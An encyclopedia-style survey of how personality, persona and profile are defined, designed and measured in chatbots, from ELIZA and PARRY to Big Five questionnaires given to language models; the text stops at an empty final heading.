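# Personality, persona and profile in conversational agents and chatbots

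## Conversational agents and why people see personality in them

A conversational agent is software that people talk or type to in ordinary language. Examples include customer-service bots, voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and apps that offer a simulated friend. Sutcliffe (2024), in *A Survey of Personality, Persona, and Profile in Conversational Agents and Chatbots*, uses "chatbot" for the same thing. Chaves and Gerosa (2019), in *How should my chatbot interact?*, found no agreed definition in the literature and used the word more narrowly, for agents that converse in text and have no body, which excludes both Siri and robots.

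Developers decide how an agent should behave, what character it should present and what facts it should store. Researchers call these personality, persona and profile, though they often use the terms interchangeably. Users also form their own impressions of an agent, and did so even when the software was little more than a list of sentence templates.

### From scripts to language models

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, the most famous early program, at MIT in the 1960s. Its procedure is simple enough to follow by hand (Weizenbaum, 1966). The program scans the user's sentence for keywords, some of which outrank others. Each keyword has templates that cut the sentence into parts, and each template has rules for building a reply from those parts. For example, the template (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words, cuts "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate"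 and "me". The rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) then puts the third part into a stock phrase, and ELIZA prints "What makes you think I hate you". If the sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA prints a content-free remark or goes back to something the user typed earlier.

The keywords and rules were in a separate file, called the script, so anyone could change how ELIZA talked without changing the program. There were scripts in English, Welsh and German. The famous one, DOCTOR, made ELIZA respond roughly like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's statements back to the patient. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), an account of getting the original code to run again after some 60 years, describes the script as containing the rules that determine ELIZA's personality.

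Weizenbaum cast ELIZA as a therapist because a therapist can keep a conversation going while knowing almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the patient, as do the knowledge and insight the patient then credits to the other speaker. According to Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Weizenbaum wanted a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret a machine in conversation, but ELIZA's fame as a chatbot obscured that purpose.

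PARRY, which the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues built at Stanford, had rather more inside it. It simulated a paranoid patient, and Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971), in *Artificial Paranoia*, gave the patient a life: a single man of 28, a post office clerk who bets on horses, once attacked a bookie over an unpaid bet and now fears that the bookie's underworld friends will come for him. The program also tracked three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust, on a scale that runs up to 20. A threat raised fear and an insult raised anger, by this rule:

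new level = old level + r × (20 − old level)

Here r is the strength of the provocation. With r at 0.3, an insult raises anger by 6 points if it starts at 0, but by only 3 if it starts at 10. After each exchange, anger fell by 1 point, fear by 0.3 and mistrust by 0.05. Every scare also raised the minimum level of mistrust, so if an interviewer upset PARRY early on, it stayed warier for the rest of the session. The levels helped determine which list of ready-made replies the program drew from.

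In *Can Expert Judges ... Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients From a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes?*, Colby and Hilf (1972) had eight psychiatrists each interview a real patient and the simulation by teletype. They then mailed pairs of transcripts to other psychiatrists and to computer scientists, and told them that one interview in each pair was with a computer. Of the psychiatrists who answered, 21 of 41 picked correctly, as did 32 of the 67 computer scientists. Both results are close to chance.

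The test was easier because the judges could only read. Colby and Hilf conceded that the 1971 program would fail if the judges asked the questions themselves. Simulating a paranoid patient also helped. PARRY searched for trigger words, ignored their context, and returned to its delusion when it had nothing else to say. Colby and colleagues pointed out that paranoid people do much the same. Both famous early programs therefore had characters whose habits made the software's lack of understanding seem natural, and it is hard to say how much of their success came from the programming rather than the choice of character.

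On 18 September 1972, someone connected PARRY to a version of DOCTOR over the early computer network, and Cerf (1973) published the transcript for entertainment in *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR*. PARRY repeatedly brings up the racetrack, DOCTOR turns each remark into a question, and the session ends with DOCTOR billing PARRY $399.29. The marginal comments jokingly treat the two as characters, although the commenter knew they were programs.

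Later systems moved away from handwritten rules. According to Sutcliffe, programs such as ALICE still used templates, while developers in the 2000s began building agents that retrieve the best reply from a large stock of existing ones, and then agents that use methods from machine translation. Neural networks came next. These are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which developers tune on examples instead of writing rules. Sutcliffe dates the first neural paper on personality in conversational agents to 2016. Today's chatbots run on language models, which are very large neural networks trained on text.

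### How a current chatbot produces a reply

The first stage is pretraining. Developers feed the network an enormous amount of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the weights to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next. An angry hotel review and a solicitor's letter continue in different ways, so a model that predicts both well has to learn a good deal about how different sorts of people write, as well as grammar. The pretrained model can continue text in many voices but has no settled voice of its own.

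In post-training, developers narrow this down by training the model further on examples of good replies and on judgements about which of two replies is better. The most likely continuation of a user's question then becomes a helpful answer. This stage also gives the model the default manner of an assistant, which is itself a kind of character.

When a company then puts the model into a product, it usually writes a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation that users normally don't see. The company might use it to give the agent a name and a job, ask for short answers, or forbid certain topics.

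When a user sends a message, the software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message into one text. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. The weights don't change during this process, so any consistency the agent shows from one turn to the next has to come from them and from the input text, which may include notes the product saved from earlier chats.

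As the model processes text, each layer of the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, which stay the same from one conversation to the next, activations depend on the text, and researchers can read and change them.

A large language model has no programmed variable for mistrust and no file of personality rules. Its manner is spread across weights that no one set by hand, which makes it much harder to say where its personality is, or whether the word applies at all. Users tend to see a personality in it even though that question is unsettled.

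### Why people see a personality anyway

Psychologists call the general habit anthropomorphism. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) defines it as inferring that nonhuman things have humanlike characteristics, motives or mental states. The paper builds on a 2007 theory by Nicholas Epley and colleagues of why the habit is stronger in some people and situations than in others. Part of the explanation is that people know far more about humans than about anything else, so anything that resembles a human brings that knowledge to mind. The theory also includes two motives.

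One reason people see personality in conversational agents is that they need connection, and when they lack it they find it in other things. Chronically lonely people anthropomorphise pets and gadgets more than others do, and when experimenters made people feel lonely, they described their pets as more humanlike.

The other motive is the wish to predict and control one's surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation. A person who can't see how a machine works can still guess what it "wants", and the guess gives some sense of order. In a survey of 49 students, Waytz and colleagues found that those whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to feel that the computer had a mind of its own (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation could have other causes, so the researchers ran an experiment in which 32 people rated 30 gadgets, including a furry alarm clock called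 Clocky. Some participants read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze, and others read only that it would do one or the other. People credited the unpredictable gadgets with more of a mind, rating them 2.02 on a seven-point scale, against 1.69 for the predictable ones.

The difference is reliable, but both scores are near the bottom of the scale. When asked to answer literally, people mostly denied that an alarm clock has intentions. People seem more likely to see intentions in a chatbot than in Clocky, because a chatbot uses language, is available to lonely people at any hour, and can answer the same question differently twice. But this is an extrapolation from gadgets that the experiment didn't test.

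### Polite to a computer

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford argued that people automatically apply the social rules of human company to computers, without believing that the computer is human. They called this idea "computers are social actors" (CASA). The best-known evidence is an experiment on politeness. Heyselaar (2023) repeated it and describes its design in detail in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*.

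Thirty students each worked alone with a desktop computer that showed them 20 facts about American culture and gave them a 12-question test. It told every student that they had answered the same 8 questions correctly, and it praised its own performance as a tutor. The program avoided the word "I" and showed no faces. The students then rated the computer on 21 adjectives such as "friendly" and "competent". Ten answered on the computer they had just used, ten on an identical machine in another room, and ten on paper. People are likely to be kinder about a lesson when the teacher asks them in person than when a stranger asks, and the students behaved as if this also applied to computers. Their average rating was 5.6 on the machine that had taught them and 4.5 on the other one.

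Heyselaar repeated the two computer conditions in 2022 with 132 people and found no difference, with an average rating of 5.7 in both. She attributes this to novelty, since a computer that commented on its own teaching was strange in the early 1990s, while desktops were ordinary thirty years later. She also suggests that people may now assume all computers are connected, and so were polite to both. The averages fit that second explanation because the rating given on the second computer rose, although comparing raw scores across three decades and two countries is unreliable. The original study also had only ten people per group, which was weak evidence for a universal claim.

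Earlier work had also found limits. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) showed that people tried harder to impress an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer. Still, the machine in the failed replication was designed to offer almost no social cues, while current chatbots offer many. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, review the later literature and judge that the core idea still holds, with exceptions such as desktop computers. That seems fair as long as "automatic" is not taken to mean "permanent", because Heyselaar cites a study in which people chatted with a bot over three weeks and rated it less likeable and less believable each time.

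People not only treat computers politely but also see particular personalities in them, and a few simple cues are enough. Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, had 48 people work through a problem-solving task with a computer that gave the same information in one of two styles. The "dominant" version used assertions and commands, displayed high confidence and always went first, while the "submissive" version used questions and suggestions, displayed low confidence and always went second. Every response was written in advance. Participants recognised the intended style but rated the two versions about equally warm and competent, so the style had conveyed a specific trait rather than a generally better or worse impression. They also preferred the computer whose style matched their own. However, participants answered a questionnaire about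 how dominant the computer was, which left them little room to reply that it had no personality.

### What this means for design

If how confidently an agent phrases things and the order of turns are enough to suggest a personality, every agent that produces sentences gives off cues. In *Conversational Agents with Personality*, Völkel (2022) concludes that users will attribute a personality to an agent whether or not the designer intended one, so the designer can either guide what users perceive or leave it to chance.

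An agent whose personality is left to chance tends to seem inconsistent. Völkel gives the example of scriptwriters who never settle how talkative their agent should be. One writes chatty dialogue and another writes terse dialogue, so the agent's manner changes for no reason the user can see. Even teams that do think about personality get little guidance. Google advised Assistant developers to list four to six adjectives and write sample dialogues that fit them, but Völkel objects that this doesn't tell anyone which adjectives matter or what behaviour conveys them.

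A chatbot built on a language model has no scriptwriters, but its operator still chooses how it comes across. If the operator leaves the system prompt blank, the chatbot has whatever manner post-training happened to produce, and users will read a personality into that.

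## What personality, persona and profile each mean

Users will see a personality in a chatbot whatever its operator does. Researchers disagree about what "personality" covers and how it differs from "persona" and "profile". Each term has a definition that other researchers cite, but these definitions are loose and overlap.

### The definitions in use

Sutcliffe uses the psychologist Jerry Burger's definition of human personality as "consistent behavior patterns and intrapersonal processes originating within the individual". The intrapersonal processes are a person's emotions, motives and thinking. This half of the definition is hard to apply to software, and researchers who write about agents tend to leave it out. Lessio and Morris (2020), in *Toward Design Archetypes for Conversational Agent Personality*, describe an agent's personality as a set of traits that is stable "across situations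 and time" and guides its behaviour. Dregger and colleagues define personality as relatively stable behavioural tendencies that give users an impression of individuality. They leave out inner experience because their theory doesn't assume that machines are conscious.

If traits guide behaviour, as Lessio and Morris say, then something in the system corresponds to each trait, and anyone who could measure it should be able to predict what the agent will do. If personality is only the pattern of behaviour, researchers can describe it by collecting the agent's replies. This second definition is easier to defend for language models, because researchers still disagree about what inside a model produces its replies.

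The usual reference for persona is *Hey Google, Do You Have a Personality?* (Pradhan and Lazar, 2021). It draws on Google's design guidance and earlier research to define an agent's persona as a fictional character that can have a name, an age, an education, a job or a backstory. Google Assistant's persona is a young woman from Colorado, the youngest daughter of a research librarian and a physics professor, with a history degree from Northwestern. She won $100,000 on a television quiz as a child and enjoys kayaking. XiaoIce, Microsoft's chatbot for China, has the persona of an 18-year-old girl who is reliable, affectionate and funny.

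Li, Galley and colleagues (2016), in *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, had earlier defined a persona as the character that an agent, like an actor, "plays or performs". They said this character consists of background facts, language use and interaction style, and that an agent may need to show different sides of it to different people.

Sutcliffe defines a profile as a set of pieces of information about a person that can guide what a chatbot does and how it responds. Under this definition, the person could be either the character or the user. Some profiles are lists of labels and values, such as "Favourite Food Item: Fish and Chips", and Sutcliffe concedes that these are a long way from personality in the traditional sense.

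### Whether to keep the words apart

Sutcliffe gives these definitions but does not apply them. Authors often call the same thing "personality" in one paragraph and "persona" in the next, so the survey treats all three terms as interchangeable and follows each author's wording.

Researchers use the three terms in overlapping ways. In *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) tried to give chatbots a consistent personality by assigning each one a persona, written as a few sentences that they called a profile. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) has a table of the instructions that define an agent's personality, with its first row labelled "Core Persona". *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites Sutcliffe for a definition of persona as a chatbot's overall character, including its tone, values and preferences, which covers most of what other researchers mean by personality.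 In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) point out that companies also differ, with some developers describing personality through statements of values and others through style presets, sliders or free-text backstories.

Sutcliffe's choice is reasonable for a survey, because sorting hundreds of papers by a distinction their authors didn't draw would mean guessing what each meant. The concepts also overlap by definition, since Pradhan and Lazar allow a persona to include a personality. They add that both serve to make the agent seem like one coherent presence. An operator who uses a language model can also put everything into a single system prompt, without having to mark where the character ends and the facts begin.

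Sun, Zhan and Such (2024) argue for separating persona from personality in *Building Better AI Agents*. If a designer tells an agent to be Sherlock Holmes, they write, it will keep to one identity. If the designer asks only for bravery and smartness, the agent might resemble Holmes at one moment and Hermione Granger at the next, since both characters fit. This thought experiment mostly shows that a detailed description constrains an agent more than a vague one does. A long enough list of traits might also keep the agent to one identity.

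A better reason for keeping the words apart is that researchers need to know what they changed. Northeastern University's *Vibe Check* compared three versions of one assistant that differed only in the intensity of their conversational style, and found that this affected how reliable and pleasant the assistant seemed. If one version had also had a name and a life story, the researchers couldn't have told which change produced the effect. *Personas Evolved* (Desai, Dubiel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a workshop partly to agree on a shared vocabulary, because researchers and developers were using "persona", "agent" and "character" interchangeably.

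From here on, personality means the relatively stable way an agent behaves across situations, such as warmly, bluntly or cautiously. A persona is the character the agent presents itself as, which may have a name, age, job or backstory. A profile is a set of recorded facts that guides the agent's replies. An agent profile describes the agent's character, and a user profile describes the user.

### A pharmacy chatbot

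Suppose a pharmacy builds a chatbot on a language model. The system prompt specifies a patient, cautious manner (personality) and the character of Margaret, a retired nurse (persona). It also contains the shop's opening hours and the customer's allergies (profile). Sutcliffe's definition of a profile covers facts about a person, so the opening hours don't strictly fit it, but they serve the same purpose.

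A customer with a recorded aspirin allergy asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a headache and whether the shop is still open. The table gives one plausible reply, then shows other replies with one part of the specification changed at a time. No model produced these replies.

| Change | Reply |
|---|---|
| None | "Hello, it's Margaret. Let's take this slowly. Your record shows an aspirin allergy, and people who react to aspirin can react to ibuprofen too. I saw it happen on the wards. Please talk to our pharmacist before you take any. We're open until eight." |
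| Personality: brisk and confident | "Margaret here. No, not with your aspirin allergy. I saw that go wrong on the wards. Ask our pharmacist for something else. Open till eight." |
| Persona: Leo, a pharmacy student | "Hello, it's Leo. Let's take this slowly. Your record shows an aspirin allergy, and people who react to aspirin can react to ibuprofen too. We covered it last term. Please talk to our pharmacist before you take any. We're open until eight." |
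| Profile: no allergies recorded, shop closes at six | "Hello, it's Margaret. Let's take this slowly. I can't see any allergies on your record, but have you ever reacted to aspirin or another painkiller? I saw it happen on the wards. Please check with our pharmacist first. We closed at six and open again at nine." |

Changing the personality makes the reply shorter and blunter but keeps the warning. When the persona changes from Margaret to Leo, he gives the same advice but claims a different source for it. Only the new profile changes the facts, and Margaret is still cautious enough to ask about allergies when the record is empty.

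The pharmacy would also have to check each part differently. Staff can compare the profile with the customer's records and correct any errors. Margaret's years on the wards are invented, so staff can't verify them and have to decide instead whether the fiction will mislead anyone. To establish that the bot is patient or cautious, they need to read many of its replies, to different customers on different days.

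In a real system, these parts are not fully separate. Caution affects what a bot says as well as its tone, so a bot with a bold enough personality might leave the warning out. Brennan and Cheong distinguish an agent's style, which is how it sounds, from its stance, which includes what it recommends, disputes and refuses. Changing the persona may also change the personality unintentionally. For example, a model trained on a lot of writing by and about nurses could well become gentler when the prompt tells it to be a nurse.

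Brennan and Cheong ran a test similar to the pharmacy example, using 17 characters that shared one model, one set of tools and one interface and differed only in their descriptions. All the characters answered factual questions correctly, but their tone and humour varied sharply. When a user had a coworker who kept taking credit for the user's work, a sceptical character and an earnest one both advised the user not to let it go and to talk to the coworker calmly. The sceptical one also recommended documenting the evidence and taking it to a manager if necessary.

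The characters differed more in style than in stance, though the evidence is thin. Each character answered each question once, in a single long conversation, and many of them noticed that someone was testing them. The descriptions also covered both who the character was and how it tended to behave. In this report's terms, Brennan and Cheong changed persona and personality together, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

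### Harder cases

A parking-payment bot that prints only "Enter plate number" and "Invalid, try again" has no name, job or past. It still has a personality under the behavioural definition, because it is consistently curt.

It is less clear whether such a bot has a persona. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 if it had one, the model generated a reply that it had none and was an AI language model made by OpenAI. They took this as a sign that the model had no specific persona, but warned that the answer might not match its designers' intentions. An agent without a name may still present itself as a helpful AI, so it seems better to say that its persona is very thin than that it has none.

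In a bot that imitates Chopin, Chopin is the persona, and the dates, places and compositions that the developer collects are the agent profile. The bot's personality is how it actually behaves, and it could get every date right and still sound nothing like Chopin. Sutcliffe lists such bots under "historical personas" and says that the historical person is the specification of the personality, but choosing a person to imitate doesn't determine how the bot will behave.

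The personas that Zhang and colleagues collected are closer to profiles. One consists of five facts: the speaker likes skiing, likes Cheetos, hates Mexican food, has been to Mexico four times this year and has a wife who no longer likes him. These facts don't determine whether he is talkative or patient, and they leave most of his life unspecified. Sun and colleagues give the similar example of an agent that a designer defines as a 21-year-old physics student from Canada. It might prefer bowling in one conversation and skiing in the next without breaking any instruction. They count this as a change of persona that is hard to detect, since a tester would have to think of asking about hobbies. The distinction between profile and personality isn't always clear, however, because another persona in Zhang and colleagues' collection includes the sentence "I am very shy", which describes a personality.

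Margaret can be cheerful in the morning and subdued in the afternoon and still have one personality, because a mood is temporary. Sun and colleagues list a character's attributes as fairly static (race), slowly changing (age) or temporary (emotional state). PARRY already worked this way, since its anger came and went while its character stayed the same.

Brennan and Cheong draw on personality psychology to explain why an agent can vary its behavior and still be consistent. Having a stable personality means responding in similar ways to similar situations, so a warm agent should treat a grieving user differently from one who is planning a trip. It would be inconsistent if it responded to similar grief with warmth one day and jokes the next for no identifiable reason. This makes personality harder to test, because a tester has to decide in advance which changes are appropriate.

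A persona is most troublesome when it implies expertise the system lacks. Sun and colleagues insist that an agent playing an ophthalmologist should be able to handle complex questions about eye disease, and that one playing a judge should know the basic statutes. Writing "you are a retired nurse" in a prompt adds no nursing knowledge to the model's weights, though it may change which knowledge the model uses. When Brennan and Cheong asked their characters whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, only the one they had described as an advanced physics student mentioned unprompted that computer arithmetic gives a slightly different answer. The others brought it up only when asked about it.

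Margaret might therefore mention more clinical points than a nameless bot, without being more accurate about them. Customers have no way to tell whether the extra points reflect greater accuracy, and they may well assume they do. Sun and colleagues cite preliminary research in which people accepted and trusted a healthcare chatbot more when it played a doctor than when it had no role.

### Two other meanings of "persona"

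In product design, a persona is a made-up user. A design team can't consult its future users at every step, so it invents some and designs for them. The software designer Alan Cooper popularised the method in his 1999 book *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*. *Goal-directed Design and the Personas Method*, a set of slides on the technique, quotes his description of personas as "hypothetical archetypes of actual users".

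Pruitt and Grudin's *Personas* describes how a team at Microsoft used personas. One was Patrick Blakeman, a small-business owner. A document recorded his typical day, his fears and his computer skills, with links to the research behind each claim. The team put its personas on posters and beer glasses and gave them email addresses.

The team also used the personas to choose features. It scored each feature for each persona, from −1 if the feature would confuse or annoy the persona to 2 if the persona would love it, and weighted each score by that persona's share of the market. In one example, three personas represent 50, 35 and 15 per cent of the market. A feature that scores 2 with the largest group and 1 with the others gets 2 × 50 + 35 + 15 = 150. A feature that annoys the largest group (−1), pleases the next (1) and leaves the smallest indifferent (0) gets −50 + 35 + 0 = −15, so the team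 should probably drop it.

Patrick never talks to a customer. The pharmacy could also have design personas, such as a man of 70 with eight prescriptions who hates typing, to represent the people Margaret would serve. Desai and colleagues explicitly distinguish the personas of conversational agents from design personas, but designers sometimes derive one from the other. XiaoIce's designers found that most of their target users were young and female, so they made the agent an 18-year-old girl. Pradhan and Lazar object that this assumes people want an agent that resembles them, and that design personas are often inaccurate because they rest on designers' assumptions.

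Language models have brought the meanings closer together. Researchers now use models to write design personas. *Using AI for User Representation* (2025) analyses 83 prompts for this task and finds that researchers mostly ask for the traditional contents, such as demographics, behaviours and attitudes. Other researchers use personas to make a model stand in for different kinds of people, or to see how it treats them. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews 63 papers that use such synthetic personas, only 35% of which discuss whether their personas represent real populations. Some of the prompts assign the model a role, as in "You are a person from New York City", while others describe the user, as in "I am a woman". Researchers call both of them personas, although the first is a character for the agent and the second is a user profile.

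In research on how language models work internally, a persona is a character that the model simulates, whether or not anyone wrote a description of it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that these characters correspond to stable regions of a model's activation space, and that the default assistant is especially privileged among them.

### Gender, age and backstory

Naming a chatbot Margaret gives it a gender and suggests an age. Voice assistants have mostly been presented as young women. Cercas Curry, Robertson and Rieser (2020), in *Conversational Assistants and Gender Stereotypes*, examined 14 well-known chatbots and found that 71% had female voices by default. When asked if it was a woman, Siri said it had no gender, but they judged its voice and name to be female.

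In a 2019 report, UNESCO argued that assistants shouldn't be female by default. As Cercas Curry and colleagues summarise its reasons, obedient female assistants reinforce the idea that women are subservient, assistants that tolerate insults and sexual harassment set an example of accepting them, and women become the "face" of the software's mistakes. Companies have replied with market research in which people find female voices more helpful and cooperative, and male voices more trustworthy. This may explain the choice commercially, but it doesn't answer the objection. If people expect help from women and authority from men, a company that designs assistants to match those expectations repeats the stereotype.

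It is also unclear whether users want what companies give them. Cercas Curry and colleagues asked participants at a public workshop to describe their ideal assistant. Of the 34 who answered, 32% wanted a robotic voice, 26% a gender-neutral one, 21% a female one and 12% a male one. Most either wanted an assistant aged between 25 and 40 or had no preference about age. Hardly anyone wanted one aged 24 or younger, although people tend to perceive existing assistants as being in their twenties. But the group was small and had chosen to attend, most participants were women, and a co-author of the UNESCO report had spoken at the event. The answers show that preferences vary, but they are weak evidence of how common each preference is.

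Cercas Curry and colleagues cite evidence that people hear a gender even in voices designed to have none, and they favour letting users configure the persona instead. Brennan and Cheong encountered a problem with this approach while designing an assistant for an event platform. The assistant had a male voice, and a faculty member asked for a female alternative. If the two versions behaved identically, organisers would be choosing only by which gender they preferred to hear in the role. Brennan and Cheong suggested giving the second agent its own character and personality, but recognised that designers might then make the woman warmer and more deferential. They propose a test in which developers change only the gender cue in the description and measure whether the agent's behaviour changes.

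Leaving a characteristic out doesn't necessarily make a persona neutral. Pradhan and Lazar found that most of the personas they reviewed had no stated race or region. They suggest that users may assume a default, probably a white Western woman. Designers in one study they discuss deliberately left a healthcare agent's race, gender and politics unspecified, but still made it submissive because they thought of it as a supporter. Pradhan and Lazar ask whether users want a submissive supporter.

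They also worry about deception, because a humanlike character can lead people to act in ways they otherwise wouldn't. They cite a study in which some users didn't want to hurt an assistant's feelings. Other researchers have asked whether such personas trick people into sharing more data. A backstory about kayaking in Colorado is unlikely to do much harm on its own, but a worried customer might rely on Margaret's nursing career when deciding whether to take a drug. The pharmacy could remove the career and keep her name and patience.

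## Which traits describe a machine's personality

Hundreds of traits, such as patience and caution, can describe a personality. Psychologists have reduced them to a few broad traits for people, and most chatbot researchers use those. Other researchers doubt that human traits suit machines and have built new lists, either from users' descriptions of agents or from language models' answers about themselves.

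### How psychologists build a trait model

Researchers usually start with the dictionary, because psychologists assume that people notice how others differ and develop words for the important differences. Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected 17,953 such terms in 1936, according to *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach* (Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues, 2020). Lewis Goldberg later cut a list of 1,710 adjectives to 339 by removing synonyms, slang and ambiguous or difficult words. Some researchers use statements about behaviour instead of single words.

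Next, many people rate themselves or someone they know on every word. The researchers then calculate the correlation between the ratings for each pair of words. A correlation of 1 means that the two ratings always rise and fall together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. People rated high on "talkative" are usually rated high on "outgoing" too, but not necessarily on "tidy".

Factor analysis then looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain all these correlations. In the simplest case, it treats each rating like this:

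rating = loading × factor + remainder

The loading shows how strongly the word depends on the factor, and the remainder covers error and whatever is specific to that word. If "talkative" has a loading of 0.8 and "outgoing" has a loading of 0.7 on the same factor, the two ratings should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The software searches for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations in the data.

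Researchers still have to decide how many factors to keep. Adding factors always improves the fit, so they often run the same analysis on random numbers and keep only the factors that explain more variance than those from the random data. They then use their judgement to name each factor after the words with the highest loadings.

A trait can't emerge from this procedure if its words aren't on the list or if the people or machines being rated don't differ in it. In a group of equally talkative people, differences in the ratings for "talkative" would be mostly noise.

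### Human models that researchers apply to chatbots

Hans Eysenck built on Carl Jung's distinction between introverts and extraverts. He described people on three dimensions: extraversion, neuroticism (as opposed to emotional stability) and psychoticism, which covers hostility and disregard for others. Sutcliffe credits Eysenck with combining dimensions, numerical scores and a questionnaire, an approach that much of the later work on chatbots follows. One team built voice agents on Eysenck's model, and users perceived the intended personalities. *LLMs and Personalities* reports that language models' answers to Eysenck's revised questionnaire and a Big Five questionnaire varied substantially when the researchers shuffled the questions.

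Raymond Cattell described personality with sixteen factors, including warmth, dominance, perfectionism and tension. They give a designer finer choices but take more questions to measure. One of the sixteen, reasoning, is an ability rather than a way of behaving.

The Big Five is now the standard model. Its traits are:

- openness: curiosity, creativity and interest in new experiences
- conscientiousness: being organised, careful and reliable
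- extraversion: being outgoing, active and assertive
- agreeableness: being kind, trusting and cooperative
- neuroticism: a tendency towards anxiety, stress and low mood

Psychologists measure personality traits with questionnaires such as the 44-item Big Five Inventory, which *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) gave to language models. Respondents rate their agreement with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative" from 1 to 5. Some items, such as "reserved", describe the opposite of the trait, so the rating is subtracted from 6. A person who gives "talkative" a 4 and "reserved" a 2 therefore scores 4 on both items, which indicates the same degree of extraversion.

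The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator is also popular, especially in workplaces. It splits each of four scales in half and so assigns everyone to one of 16 types. Dregger and colleagues note that it lacks robust empirical validation, although practitioners use it to design agents. Much of the problem comes from splitting the scales. Most people score near the middle of such scales, not in two distinct groups, so someone close to the dividing line can easily get a different type if they retake the test.

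### The case for borrowing the Big Five

The argument for applying the Big Five to machines rests on three claims:

1. People describe agents with the words they use for each other.
2. Those words form the same five groups when they apply to machines.
3. The five traits help designers decide how an agent should behave.

If all three are true, researchers can compare agents on a familiar scale, reuse existing questionnaires and draw on decades of findings about how, say, extraverts talk.

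### The words people use for agents

To collect adjectives for voice assistants, Völkel and colleagues asked 135 people in an online survey for five adjectives, had 30 people try Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant in a laboratory, and searched 30,000 app reviews. The most common answers were ordinary words for people. In the survey, 34% of participants wrote "helpful" and 24% wrote "friendly". In the laboratory, 90% used "helpful" and 67% used "friendly". Participants also gave "robotic" and "impersonal", and the reviews contained "laggy" and "clunky". The laboratory participants had first practised by describing a friend or relative, which may have encouraged them to use words for people.

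Whole statements from human questionnaires transfer less well than single adjectives. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Aren't Human* that items such as "I am the life of the party" and "I leave my belongings around" make no sense for a language model. The same researchers then examined five Big Five questionnaires in *Personality Without Persons?* (2026) and found that the original human items didn't suit language models well enough, but that items adapted for them could. Dregger and colleagues report that two of these questionnaires, one for humans and one supposedly for machines, scored only .29 for suitability, where researchers usually want at least .80.

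The claim about words is roughly right, as long as researchers rewrite the statements and add a few words that nobody would use to describe a person.

### Whether the words form the same groups

Völkel and colleagues merged their adjectives with Goldberg's 339 and reduced the result to 349. They then asked 744 people to rate the assistant they used most, on a four-point scale from "untypical" to "typical". Factor analysis produced ten factors instead of five.

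| Factor | Words with the highest loadings | Related Big Five trait, according to Völkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Confrontational | abusive, negligent, deceitful | none given |
| Dysfunctional | reckless, lazy, irritated | none given |
| Serviceable | informative, functional, capable | conscientiousness, in part |
| Unstable | nervous, depressive, rude | neuroticism, in part |
| Approachable | peaceful, easy-going, gentle | agreeableness |
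| Social-entertaining | humorous, playful, funny | none given |
| Social-inclined | agreeable, willing, likeable | agreeableness |
| Social-assisting | pragmatic, fastidious, scrupulous | agreeableness |
| Self-conscious | independent, assertive, competitive | none given |
| Artificial | synthetic, robotic, intrusive | none given |

Many of the factors mix character with technical quality. "Dysfunctional", for example, includes "moody" and "inoperable". Agreeableness is spread over three factors, perhaps because all the agents were assistants, which are meant to be agreeable.

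The ten factors aren't a settled alternative. They explain 49% of the variation in the ratings, similar to the figure for human questionnaires, but 86 of the 349 words don't clearly belong to any of them. The 744 people rated only three assistants, so most of the variation must have come from differences between users rather than products. A user who is fed up with Alexa may well call it abusive, negligent and unstable, which would explain why "confrontational" and "unstable" are strongly correlated (0.64). Völkel and colleagues also suspect that some factors partly reflect whether people like the assistant.

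Other researchers have looked for the five groups in language models' answers about themselves, which could follow a different pattern from users' impressions of the models. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reported that the answers did not group the way people's answers do, and that models often agreed with both "I am introverted" and "I am extraverted".

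*Personality Without Persons?* tested this on a much larger scale, with 244 models from 49 families. It used the questionnaire that had suited language models best, so absurd items were no longer a problem, but the five factors still didn't appear. Four of the five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least .92 between them. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores, which makes the questionnaire nearly useless for telling one model from another.

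Post-training may be part of the reason. The researchers found that models trained to follow instructions scored higher on socially desirable traits than their pretrained versions. If developers all train their models to be pleasant and diligent, their answers may mostly reflect one general tendency to sound like a good assistant.

*LLMs Aren't Human* makes a broader case against calling any of this personality. It describes a human trait as internal, stable over time and consistent across situations, and adds that a trait distinguishes individuals, influences behaviour and usefully describes the person. The paper concludes that language models fully satisfy none of these six criteria. However, the evidence it reviews on stability and behaviour is mixed or missing, which doesn't show that models lack these features. And if personality is defined as a pattern of behaviour, traits don't need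 to be internal. The failure to find five factors is a more serious problem for the Big Five, because it counts against that framework under either definition.

### Whether the five traits guide design

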